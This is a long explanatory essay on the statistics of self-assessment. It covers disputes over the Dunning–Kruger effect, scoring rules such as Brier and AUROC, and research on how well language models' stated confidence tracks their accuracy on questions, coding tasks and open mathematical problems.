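Self-estimates usually have a highest and a lowest possible value. A student heading for 97 out of 100 can predict a grade at most 3 points too high, but could easily predict one 15 points too low. Students near the bottom of the scale have more room to overestimate than to underestimate.

Magnus and Peresetsky tested whether this could explain the whole pattern. Halfway through a statistics exam, 665 students in Moscow predicted their final grade out of 100, and earned a bonus point if they came within three points. Magnus and Peresetsky adjusted the predictions so that they were right on average in each year, which removed any general overconfidence. They then assumed that each prediction was the student's actual grade plus a random error, confined to the 0-to-100 scale. The model produced overestimates among weak students and underestimates among strong ones. They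 report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect is a statistical artefact that needs no psychological explanation.

Estimating the random error from individual predictions gave a standard deviation of 12.7 points, and the model then matched the average predictions of weak students better than those of strong ones. Choosing values to match the average curve directly gave the closest fit, but raised the standard deviation of the random error to 29.6 points. The gaps between students' predictions and grades had a standard deviation of only 13, which makes that fit less convincing. The ends of the scale probably contribute to the pattern without explaining all of it.

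Magnus and Peresetsky also clear up a common confusion about regression to the mean. It depends on the slope, which is how much the self-estimate rises for each extra point of score:

slope = correlation × (spread of self-estimates / spread of scores).

In the table above, the two spreads were equal, so the slope equaled the correlation. But suppose four people score 2, 4, 6 and 8 and rate themselves 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, and the slope is 0.5. The weakest person overestimates himself by 2 and the strongest underestimates himself by 1, even though there is no randomness in the ratings.

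In the earlier formula, R = T + b(5 − T), the slope is 1 − b. A slope of 0.3 could mean that people systematically shift their reports 70 per cent of the way to the middle of the scale, or that their reports are mostly guesswork. The correlation can help to tell these apart, because systematic shifting leaves it high and guesswork lowers it. If the least humble people overstate their humility the most, that is weak evidence for the humility paradox, because almost any imperfect questionnaire would produce the same pattern. A clearly negative slope would be much better evidence, because guesswork can flatten the slope to zero but can't make it negative, except by chance in a small sample.

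### Testing for the pattern

Krueger and Mueller's *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), a reply to the original study, started the statistical dispute. They repeated the experiment and looked for a third variable, such as skill at judging one's own answers, that would explain the link between low scores and overestimation, but none that they tested did. The errors also stopped being lopsided once they removed either regression or the better-than-average effect, as in the second and third rows of the table.

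Critics also object that the usual analysis uses the same test score twice, first to sort people by ability and then to calculate their error. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping". Bad luck on the test can put someone in the lowest group and also make them appear to overestimate themselves. The remedy is to sort people with one test and calculate their errors with another.

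David Dunning replied in The Psychologist that the effect persists after this remedy. When Jan Feld and colleagues sorted students by their grades in previous courses, the effect shrank somewhat but remained. Dunning added that it also remains when researchers correct for unreliable tests.

That rules out bad luck on the test as the whole explanation, but not regression to the mean. Suppose two versions of a test correlate at 0.75, and self-estimates relate to each version as they did in the first row of the table. If we sort people by their scores on the first version, the lowest quarter will average −0.95 on the second, because their bad luck on the first won't carry over. They will still rate themselves at 0.02, so the error falls from 1.29 to 0.97. Most of the error remains because a second test doesn't remove the guesswork in the self-estimates or the general tendency to rate oneself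 highly.

Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) proposed two tests that avoid sorting people into quarters. Both begin with the straight line that best predicts self-estimates from scores. The Glejser test checks whether people with low scores are further from that line, in either direction, than people with high scores. If they are, the distances will correlate negatively with the scores. The other test adds a curve:

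self-estimate = a + b₁ × score + b₂ × score².

If b₂ is positive, the line steepens as scores rise, so self-estimates follow ability more closely among able people. A general tendency to overrate oneself raises the whole line without bending it, and regression to the mean flattens it, so neither should produce this steepening on its own.

Gignac and Zajenkowski gave 929 people an intelligence test and asked them to rate their own intelligence on a 25-point scale. The spread of self-ratings around the regression line barely changed with test score (Glejser correlation = −.05), and the relationship between self-ratings and test scores was essentially linear. The researchers concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artefact.

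In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objects to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the answers into IQ points. They turned 1 into 40, 2 into 45 and so on up to 160, so someone who marked 20 out of 25 got a self-estimated IQ of 135. Only about one person in a hundred has an IQ that high. Hiller thinks someone who marked 20 more likely meant the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112. He also notes that the most intelligent people in the sample appeared to overestimate themselves, whereas most studies find the opposite.

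Multiplying every answer by five and adding 35 can't change the outcome of either test. Hiller's objection matters because both tests assume that each step on the 25-point scale represents the same difference in intelligence. If steps near the ends represent larger differences, as he suggests, a relationship that looks straight on the original scale might be curved in IQ points. Hiller did not reanalyse the data, and he admits he can't be sure what people meant by their answers. Gignac and Zajenkowski stood by their conclusion in a reply, *Still No Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2023). For future studies, Hiller advises researchers to ask people for a percentile or show them the distribution of IQ scores before they answer.

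Curtis Dunkel and colleagues (2023) applied the same tests to a nationally representative American survey and found a modest effect. Their measure of self-assessed intelligence combined just two questions, one with six possible answers and one with four, so Hiller's objection applies to it too.

Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) used better measures in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*. Their data covered 4,429 people born in Britain in one week of 1970, who took 18 tests at the ages of 5, 10 and 16. At 10 and 16, they also answered seven questions about whether they were clever or good at subjects such as mathematics. Combining so many tests reduces the effect of luck on the scores. Measured and self-assessed ability had a correlation of .50, and the quadratic coefficient was positive (b₂ = 0.119), meaning that self-assessments rose more steeply at higher levels of ability. They rose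 by about 0.32 for each unit of ability at one standard deviation below average, compared with 0.79 at one standard deviation above.

Adamecz and colleagues conclude that the effect exists. Including the curve increased the share of variation in self-assessments that ability explains from 25.0 to 27.6 per cent, which they describe as a 10 per cent improvement and contrast with 1.1 per cent in Dunkel and colleagues' study. If the 1.1 per cent is a share of all variation, as such figures usually are, the fair comparison is between 2.6 and 1.1 percentage points. The curve could also come partly from the questions, most of which offered no more than three answers. A struggling pupil who has already said no to everything can't give a lower self-assessment, which would flatten the bottom of the curve. Because the study set the average of both measures to zero, its results can't show whether people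 overrated themselves in general.

Smaller studies have found less evidence of the pattern. Hofer and colleagues tested 281 people, mostly students, on verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence. Sorting people into quarters produced the familiar pattern for verbal and spatial intelligence, but the newer tests gave some support for it only for verbal intelligence. The verbal test was also the least reliable of the three, and low reliability at the extremes can itself create a curve. In two studies of creativity, Lebuda and colleagues found the pattern every time they sorted people into quarters, but only one of eight analyses showed a significant curve, and the second study did not reproduce it.

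The pattern is therefore easy to find, but any extra inaccuracy among the least able is small and appears only in some data. Averages also hide large differences between individuals. According to an article on Social Science Space, nearly 80 per cent of the unskilled students in one team's data estimated their scores fairly well, 3.9 per cent clearly underestimated them, and the remaining students, about one in six, were unaware that they were unskilled.

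### Testing the proposed cause

Even a reliable curve wouldn't show that weak performers overestimate themselves because they can't recognise their mistakes. Replication Index, a blog about research methods, describes a simpler possibility. Suppose everyone misses half of their mistakes. A student who gets 4 out of 20 questions right has made 16 mistakes, notices 8, and thinks she got 12 right. A student who gets 16 right has made 4 mistakes, notices 2, and thinks she got 18 right. The first overestimates her score by 8 and the second by 2, although they are equally good at spotting mistakes.

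Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, set out to separate two psychological causes. In their model, people start with an opinion of their own ability and revise it according to how well they think they did on each question. If p is the chance of answering correctly and ε is the chance of misjudging whether an answer was correct, the chance of thinking it was correct is

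(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Suppose a weak student answers 20 per cent of questions correctly and a strong one 90 per cent. If both misjudge a fifth of their right answers and a fifth of their wrong ones, they will think they got 32 and 74 per cent right. If the weak student instead misjudges 40 per cent of each and the strong one 5 per cent, they will think they got 44 and 86 per cent right. The weak student's overestimate doubles from 12 to 24 percentage points, and the strong student's underestimate shrinks from 16 to 4.

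In one version of the model, ε is the same for everyone, and weak performers overestimate themselves only because they started with a fairly good opinion of their ability and the test did not fully change it. In the other, ε is higher for people with lower scores, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation implies. The two versions predict different curves, and when Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people in each, the second version fitted better.

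Jansen and colleagues provide the best evidence for the dual burden, but it is indirect. They inferred how well people recognise their mistakes from the relationship between actual and estimated total scores. A different model, in which low performers recognise their mistakes as well as others do, might fit those scores equally well.

In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) measured that ability directly. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles where they chose which of two shapes completed a pattern. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. Participants then did another 90, rated their confidence after each one, and estimated their overall performance at the end. Measuring skill on separate puzzles avoided double dipping, and the Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared. Skill correlated at −.57 with errors in people's estimated rank and at −.43 with errors in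 their estimated score.

The confidence ratings supported one part of Kruger and Dunning's explanation, that weak performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But weak performers also had less information to go on, since someone who can't solve a puzzle has little basis for knowing whether a guess was right. Once McIntosh and colleagues allowed for this, weak performers judged their answers as well as strong performers did. Weak performers were also less confident, which fits poorly with the popular picture of incompetent people as very confident.

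McIntosh and colleagues then divided the link between skill and errors in estimated rank into a part mediated by test performance and a part mediated by the confidence measures. Performance contributed −0.69, while the confidence measures contributed +0.15, slightly weakening the pattern. The researchers conclude that their results refute the dual-burden account.

The large figure for performance is expected, because the error is the self-estimate minus performance. The contribution of the confidence measures is more informative, because the dual burden requires it to be negative. However, the study used only one kind of puzzle and a fairly small group of educated people. McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that people who confidently apply a wrong rule might be different. Someone who misremembers a grammar rule could be confidently wrong, whereas someone stuck on a puzzle can usually tell.

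Both studies found that weak performers are worse at telling which of their answers are right, but the studies disagree about whether this is why weak performers overrate themselves. An evaluator who finds that the lowest scorers overrate themselves most should report the pattern without claiming that those people can't see their own faults.

### Choosing a comparison for each person

Evaluators who want to score each person's self-enhancement often use one of two comparisons when a trait, such as kindness or leadership, has no objective test. Both start with the person's self-rating. A better-than-average measure subtracts the person's ratings of other people, while a self-against-others measure subtracts other people's ratings of the person.

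Virginia Kwan and colleagues (2004) argued that each comparison leaves something out, and combined them in what they called a componential approach. Leaving aside corrections for group size, self-enhancement is

self-rating − group average − generosity − reputation.

Generosity is how far above the group average a person rates others, and reputation is how far above that average others rate that person. In an invented example, three colleagues each rate their own leadership 6 out of 7 in a group where the average rating is 4.

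| | Rating given to others | Rating received from others | Better-than-average | Self against others | Componential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 4 | 6 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel | 6 | 4 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Hanna | 4 | 4 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The better-than-average measure counts Farah as a self-enhancer even though her colleagues agree that she is an excellent leader. The self-against-others measure counts Gabriel as one, but he thinks highly of everybody. Only Hanna rates herself higher than both her reputation and how she rates people would predict. Meagher and colleagues used the same reasoning to look for self-enhancement among students who called themselves humble.

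The componential approach still depends on colleagues' opinions. If colleagues underrate a quiet but capable leader, her accurate self-rating will count as self-enhancement. The approach also needs a group whose members all rate one another, so few employers or clinics could use it.

### Using the error to predict something else

Researchers often go on to ask whether people who overrate themselves are happier, more popular or worse paid. Let S be a person's self-rating, C the criterion and Y the outcome. The obvious analysis predicts Y from S − C:

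Y = a + b(S − C) = a + bS − bC.

Predicting an outcome from S − C, the self-rating minus the criterion, assumes that the two have equal and opposite effects, which may be false. Suppose that pay correlates at .5 with ability (C) and that self-ratings (S) have no further effect on it. If self-ratings and ability are equally spread out and correlate at .3, S − C will correlate with pay at −.30. Overrating oneself will seem to lower pay, but the correlation arises because people with low ability earn less and also tend to have a larger S − C.

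Some researchers instead use residuals, which measure how far someone's self-rating is above or below what their score predicts. Adamecz and colleagues did this to compare men and women. Residuals don't correlate with ability, so they avoid the mistake about pay. But a residual of zero means only that someone's self-rating is typical of people with the same score. If everyone overrated themselves by one point, every residual could be zero. Residuals also can't separate the effect of overrating oneself from the effect of having a high opinion of oneself, accurate or not.

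Sarah Humberg and colleagues (2018) proposed condition-based regression to make that distinction. It lets the two measures have separate effects:

Y = c₀ + c₁S + c₂C.

A person overrates himself more if his self-rating is higher for the same ability, or if his ability is lower for the same self-rating. So if overrating oneself raises the outcome, c₁ must be positive and c₂ negative. The next table applies this to three invented outcomes, with all measures in standard deviations and the correlation between S and C still .3.

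| What raises the outcome | c₁ | c₂ | Correlation with S − C | Correlation with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high opinion of oneself | 0.30 | 0 | .18 | .29 |
| Overrating oneself | 0.15 | −0.15 | .18 | .14 |
| Low ability | 0 | −0.30 | .18 | 0 |

The correlation with S − C is the same in all three cases, but the regression distinguishes them. Suppose the outcome is happiness, and two people both rate themselves one standard deviation above average. One is right, and the other is actually one standard deviation below average. In the second row, the equation is Y = 0.15S − 0.15C, so we would expect the accurate person to be at 0 and the mistaken one at 0.30, because only the error in their self-rating matters. In the first row, we would expect both to be at 0.30, because only how highly they rate themselves matters.

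Both coefficients need to differ reliably from zero before we can conclude that overrating oneself has an effect. Random error in the criterion, C, pulls c₂ towards zero, so using a short test or one friend's ratings as the criterion could hide a real effect.

### Whether weaker code models overestimate themselves more

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six language models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral and Phi-3, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It measured overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers. It reports that weaker models were more overconfident, and that models were generally more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, where they did worse.

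Overconfidence is measured as stated confidence minus accuracy, so a weaker model can appear more overconfident without being worse at judging itself. Suppose two models both state 80 per cent confidence in every answer. One gets 50 per cent right and is overconfident by 30 points, while the other gets 75 per cent right and is overconfident by 5. Neither model's stated confidence reflects how well it is doing, so the weaker one is no worse at self-assessment. Its overconfidence is still a practical problem because users can't rely on the stated confidence, but it is not evidence of the deficit that Kruger and Dunning proposed.

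Double dipping probably matters less here than in studies of people. Most languages had about 1,000 questions, so luck would typically change a model's accuracy by only about 1.6 percentage points. It matters more for some rare languages. Ceylon had 90 questions, so luck would typically change accuracy by about 5 points.

The researchers' second measure of confidence has a more serious problem. They showed a model pairs of questions and asked which one it was more confident of answering. From these choices they ranked the questions with Elo, a rating system for chess players, and a similar system, then rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1. This is useful for comparing a model's confidence in Python with its confidence in COBOL. But it can't show whether one model is more confident than another, because each model's questions are ranked only against one another. A rating of 0.5 also doesn't mean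 that a model expects to get half the questions right, so subtracting its accuracy from the rating makes little sense. Hiller's objection to treating a 25-point scale as IQ applies here with more force. If average ratings end up near the middle of the scale for every model, weaker models will automatically look more overconfident, and strong ones will look underconfident.

The published correlations don't settle the matter, because they relate accuracy to "AC − RC", which appears to mean the first measure of confidence minus the second rather than confidence minus accuracy. The main correlation is positive (.775), and the accompanying text says that overestimation is higher for models and languages with better performance, which is the opposite of the Dunning–Kruger effect. The results for the six models are identical to those for the 37 languages, including a p-value of about 0.00000002.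 That p-value fits 37 cases, but with six, a correlation of .775 would have a p-value of about .07 and could easily be due to chance.

The researchers leave open whether the effect is purely statistical. They could test this by splitting the questions for each language in half, using one half to rank the languages by difficulty and the other to calculate the errors. They could then plot stated confidence against accuracy, check whether the relationship is curved, and compare the result with a hypothetical model that always states the same confidence. Six models are too few to show whether weaker models judge themselves less accurately, but 37 languages are enough to look for a curve within each model. To find out whether a model recognises its mistakes, they would also need to compare its confidence in individual right and wrong answers.

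## Measuring calibration from confidence in single answers

Asking for a confidence with every answer gives an evaluator far more evidence than one overall self-estimate. It also makes calibration the easiest of the three traits to score, because each self-reported number can be compared with whether the answer was right, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the respondent. The choice of score matters because an overconfident person could lower all her numbers by the same amount, which might cure the overconfidence on average without showing which of her answers to doubt.

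### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy distinguish between overestimating one's score, ranking oneself too high among others, and overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually measure overprecision with numerical questions, such as how long the Nile is. Respondents give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer, but the ranges contain it less than half the time.

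A person can be overconfident in one way and underconfident in another. Suppose a class expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz that turns out to be easy, and everyone scores 9. A typical student might guess that she got 8 and, knowing less about her classmates, that they got 7. She has underestimated her score and ranked herself too high, although both guesses were reasonable given what she knew. Moore and Healy think people tend to rank themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones because they know less about how others did than about how they did themselves.

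An evaluator can't use confidence in a single answer to distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur has also overestimated her chance of being right. The evaluator can separate the two by asking her to estimate her total score and give a range around it. To find out whether she ranks herself too high, the evaluator also has to ask her about other people.

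Language models show clear overprecision. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a 95 per cent interval for each. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned before answering. Some questions were vague, such as how many Germans are "extremely high" in conscientiousness, but vagueness is a reason to give a wider interval.

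### Scoring a hundred answers

Let p be the confidence stated in an answer, as a proportion, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, so lower is better. At 90 per cent confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81.

To see what makes up the score, group the answers by stated confidence. For each group, let w be its share of all the answers and a the proportion that were right, and let A be the proportion right overall. Then

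Brier score = Σw(p − a)² − Σw(a − A)² + A(1 − A).

The calibration term, Σw(p − a)², is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every group. Resolution, Σw(a − A)², is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy. The remaining term, A(1 − A), depends only on the proportion of answers that were right. Many AI researchers instead report the expected calibration error, Σw|p − a|, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

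Suppose four people each get 60 of 100 answers right, so that A(1 − A) is 0.24 for all of them.

| | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 90% on everything | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Julia | 60% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Karim | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the rest (15 right) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
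| Lena | 95% on 50 answers (45 right), 75% on the rest (15 right) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Julia and Karim are both perfectly calibrated, but only Karim's numbers help anyone decide which answers to check. Expected calibration error alone doesn't distinguish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring this error close to zero by always stating its overall accuracy. Such a model resembles the agent that ends every reply with "this may be wrong". The error also depends on which bins researchers choose, because real confidences take many values and have to be pooled.

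Lena's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as Karim's does, but her numbers are too high, and her Brier score is slightly worse than Julia's. An evaluator who knows Lena's record could correct her numbers, but no correction could add information to Julia's. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is .81 for Karim and Lena, and .50, which is chance level, for Ivan and Julia.

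The Brier score has another advantage, which is that exaggeration doesn't pay. Suppose someone thinks she has a chance q of being right and states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She controls only (p − q)², which is smallest when she states exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between p and y is not a proper scoring rule. Someone who thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of being right would expect to score 0.48 if she said so and 0.40 if she claimed certainty. Lower scores are better, so she would benefit from exaggerating.

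A proper scoring rule encourages sincere confidence ratings only if the respondent wants a good score. A language model has nothing to gain from a good score unless its developers trained it on such scores, so grading its answers with the rule doesn't make them sincere.

### Getting a confidence out of a model

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could judge fairly accurately what they knew. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later results varied with the task, the model and how researchers measured confidence. Only some of the main methods use a self-report.

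| Method | What the evaluator records | Self-report? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The number the model gives when asked how sure it is | Yes |
| P(True) | The probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true | Yes, but read from the model's probabilities |
| Token probability | The probability the model assigned to the words of its answer | No |
| Repeated sampling | How often the model gives the same answer when asked many times | No |
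| Abstention | Whether the model declines to answer when it has the option | Partly, since "I don't know" is also a statement about itself |

Each method can mislead. Repeated sampling makes a model look certain if it makes the same mistake every time. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that token probabilities are hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing first. Once the model has concluded that the answer is C, it will almost certainly write "C", even if its reasoning was shaky.

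Abstention depends on caution as well as knowledge. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the option to abstain on questions it had already answered twice. It abstained on 94 per cent of those it had got wrong both times, but also on 62 per cent of those it had got right. A model's decision to search can also be informative. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four models chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong.

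The methods can also give different results for the same answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did (AUROCs of .62 to .80, against .51 to .68). But the ratings generally predicted the model's later decision better than they predicted correctness.

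Kumaran then removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was almost unrelated to correctness. Noise that affected both the rating and the decision could produce this pattern, but the rating would still be a better guide to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right.

Tran found further disagreements between the confidence measures when users replied to Qwen2.5-7B's answers. The model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy was steady or rising, while the probability it assigned to the wording of its answer often rose. P(True) barely changed unless the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer.

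A gap between token probabilities and a stated percentage isn't evidence that the model is lying, because neither directly measures what the model believes. But if token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones and the stated numbers don't, the model has information that its self-report leaves out, so the fault is at least partly in the reporting. An evaluator of self-report should score the stated numbers and use the other measures to find the source of the errors.

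### How well models do on questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest, as people are.

The clearest evidence comes from LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues designed so that they could vary the difficulty and calculate the true probabilities. Each prompt gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model predicts when the person will die and gives the probability that its prediction is within a certain number of years. The true probability comes from American life tables. With a one-year margin, the models gave an average probability of 34.2 per cent when the true figure was 9.6 per cent. With a 20-year margin, they gave 80.5 per cent when it was 92.0 per cent.

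Average overconfidence therefore depends heavily on how many hard questions the test contains. Confidence that responds too little to difficulty will produce this pattern, much as regression to the mean complicated the Dunning–Kruger dispute. The 11 models, all now old, differed greatly in how much their confidence responded to difficulty. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged .94 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and .48 for the other six. One of those six, Claude Haiku 3, stated nearly the same confidence however hard the question was.

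Some newer models have matched a person's overall score on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions written by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Of the 15 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, and so best, Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five models did worse than that.

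Gemini and the volunteer scored almost the same, but the volunteer made up for getting fewer answers right by better judging which ones to doubt. Gemini got 82.7 per cent right, so it could have scored 0.143 by giving that figure as its confidence every time. Its actual confidences improved on this by only 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5 per cent right, for which the same calculation gives 0.208, and improved on it by 0.103. The volunteer was only one person, with internet access and a minute for each question, so the comparison doesn't establish how people in general would do.

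Results for other recent models vary widely with the task. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a demanding question set. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, but its confidence was still 10.1 points above its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers at least 90 per cent confidence, so its ratings were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one condition, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5 per cent, and 82.9 per cent of them were right.

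Models did worse still in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where they had to judge which of several answers a teenager had written. The correlation between confidence and correctness was .12 for Claude Fable 5, −.02 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model's confidence ratings stayed within their own narrow range, so a rating was more useful for identifying the model than for predicting whether its answer was right.

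In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a text without searching the web. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated at least 25 per cent confidence, it was right 87 per cent of the time. A user who dismissed every answer with less than 50 per cent confidence could therefore discard correct ones.

### More confidence in its own answers

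A model may also judge an answer more favourably because the answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this with six open-weight models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed each model a multiple-choice question with a possible answer, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

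Every model was more confident in answers that appeared to be its own. The difference averaged 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and nearly 27 when the models chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high". The paper describes this as up to 26 per cent more confidence. The effect was much weaker in the larger Llama model, at 1.5 points for stated percentages.

The models had not chosen most of these answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented all four options for each question in turn, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. This isolates the effect of apparent authorship but also means almost anything that lowered confidence would improve calibration. Moving the answer to the user's turn improved calibration, but an evaluator would still need to check whether the lower confidence ratings were any better for telling right answers from wrong ones.

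The preference resembles an arrogant person's partiality, but training could explain it without arrogance. A model learns to continue conversations in which the assistant stands by what it has written. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions were worse calibrated than the same models before that training, even without the conversational format. The fact that an answer appears to be the model's own therefore explains only part of the overconfidence.

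### Forecasting success on longer tasks

A model can also estimate its chance of success before it starts a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model's average estimate was higher than the share of tasks it solved, although most models' estimates separated easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

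In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid a dollar if the model solved a task and cost it a dollar if it failed. They chose tasks so that a model could solve about half, and told it the result of each contract it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. The chances of success it stated fell much less and stayed too high, so they didn't reflect most of what it had learned. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices and made almost no profit.

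On a set of software repairs that each took many steps, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though longer tasks give a model more evidence about its progress. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found large errors in confidence even after the work was finished, when a separate copy of each model inspected the results of 100 difficult repairs.

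| Model | Average estimated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than these reviews did, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair makes the reviewer more confident. A model's bias towards its own work can't be the whole explanation, because although GPT favoured its own repairs by 23 points, Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own.

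Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. But GPT's estimates fell about as much for good repairs (11 points) as for bad ones (12), so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at telling them apart, like the cautious prompt in HumbleBench. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, but with only 100 tasks the difference was not significant.

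The effect of difficulty appears here too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on tasks they would carry out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

The hardest test so far used unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each. The researchers removed 13, including some that already had solutions and two that the model had answered only by exploiting a condition missing from the wording. For the remaining 87, the model's estimates implied about 54 successes,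 but it settled nine.

The model's Brier score was 0.351. Applying the earlier formula to the published results gives a calibration term of about 0.27, a resolution term of 0.01 and an A(1 − A) term of 0.09. Nearly all the error came from stated chances that were too high. The AUROC was .714, so the forecasts helped to rank the problems. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance, compared with five of the other 70. But there were only nine successes, and several came from linked problems that the model settled with the same idea, so the true AUROC could be far from .714.

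Selection probably explains part of the overconfidence. The model chose problems it thought it could solve, so it was more likely to include those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its forecasts might be less inflated for problems that someone else chose.

### From knowledge of facts to knowledge of conduct

Good calibration on factual questions doesn't require much self-knowledge. A model may have learned that questions about obscure villages are hard and questions about capital cities are easy, which would help it predict anyone's mistakes. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted the model's own. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could identify who wrote 92 per cent of stories by writers it said it knew well, and under 2 per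 cent of texts by those it said it didn't know. That self-report was accurate, but a list of famous authors might have predicted much the same results.

Calibration may not carry over even from one factual task to another. Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence in forecasting baseball, solving pattern puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor ranking oneself too high was stable across tasks. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how researchers measure it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found a similar limit in models trained to predict their own accuracy. On unfamiliar subjects, the models' confidence tracked the consistency of their answers rather than their accuracy.

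Calibration on single answers is even less direct evidence that a model can describe its own conduct. A model may accurately estimate how often it gets chemistry questions right but not how often it gives in when a user insists on a mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models described themselves as 77.5 per cent altruistic on average, but their choices were altruistic 65.6 per cent of the time. The size of that gap is doubtful because the first figure is a questionnaire score converted to a percentage, which may not correspond to a percentage of choices.

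An evaluator can avoid the conversion by asking for a forecast of a specific act. The evaluator could ask a model for the probability that it will correct itself when a user points out a real error, and separately for the probability that it will give in when the user is wrong. The evaluator would then stage each situation many times in new conversations and compute the Brier score from the forecasts and the results. With enough different situations, resolution would show whether the forecasts distinguish the situations in which the model behaves well from those in which it doesn't, or reflect only its average behavior.

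## Checking whether questionnaires predict what a language model does

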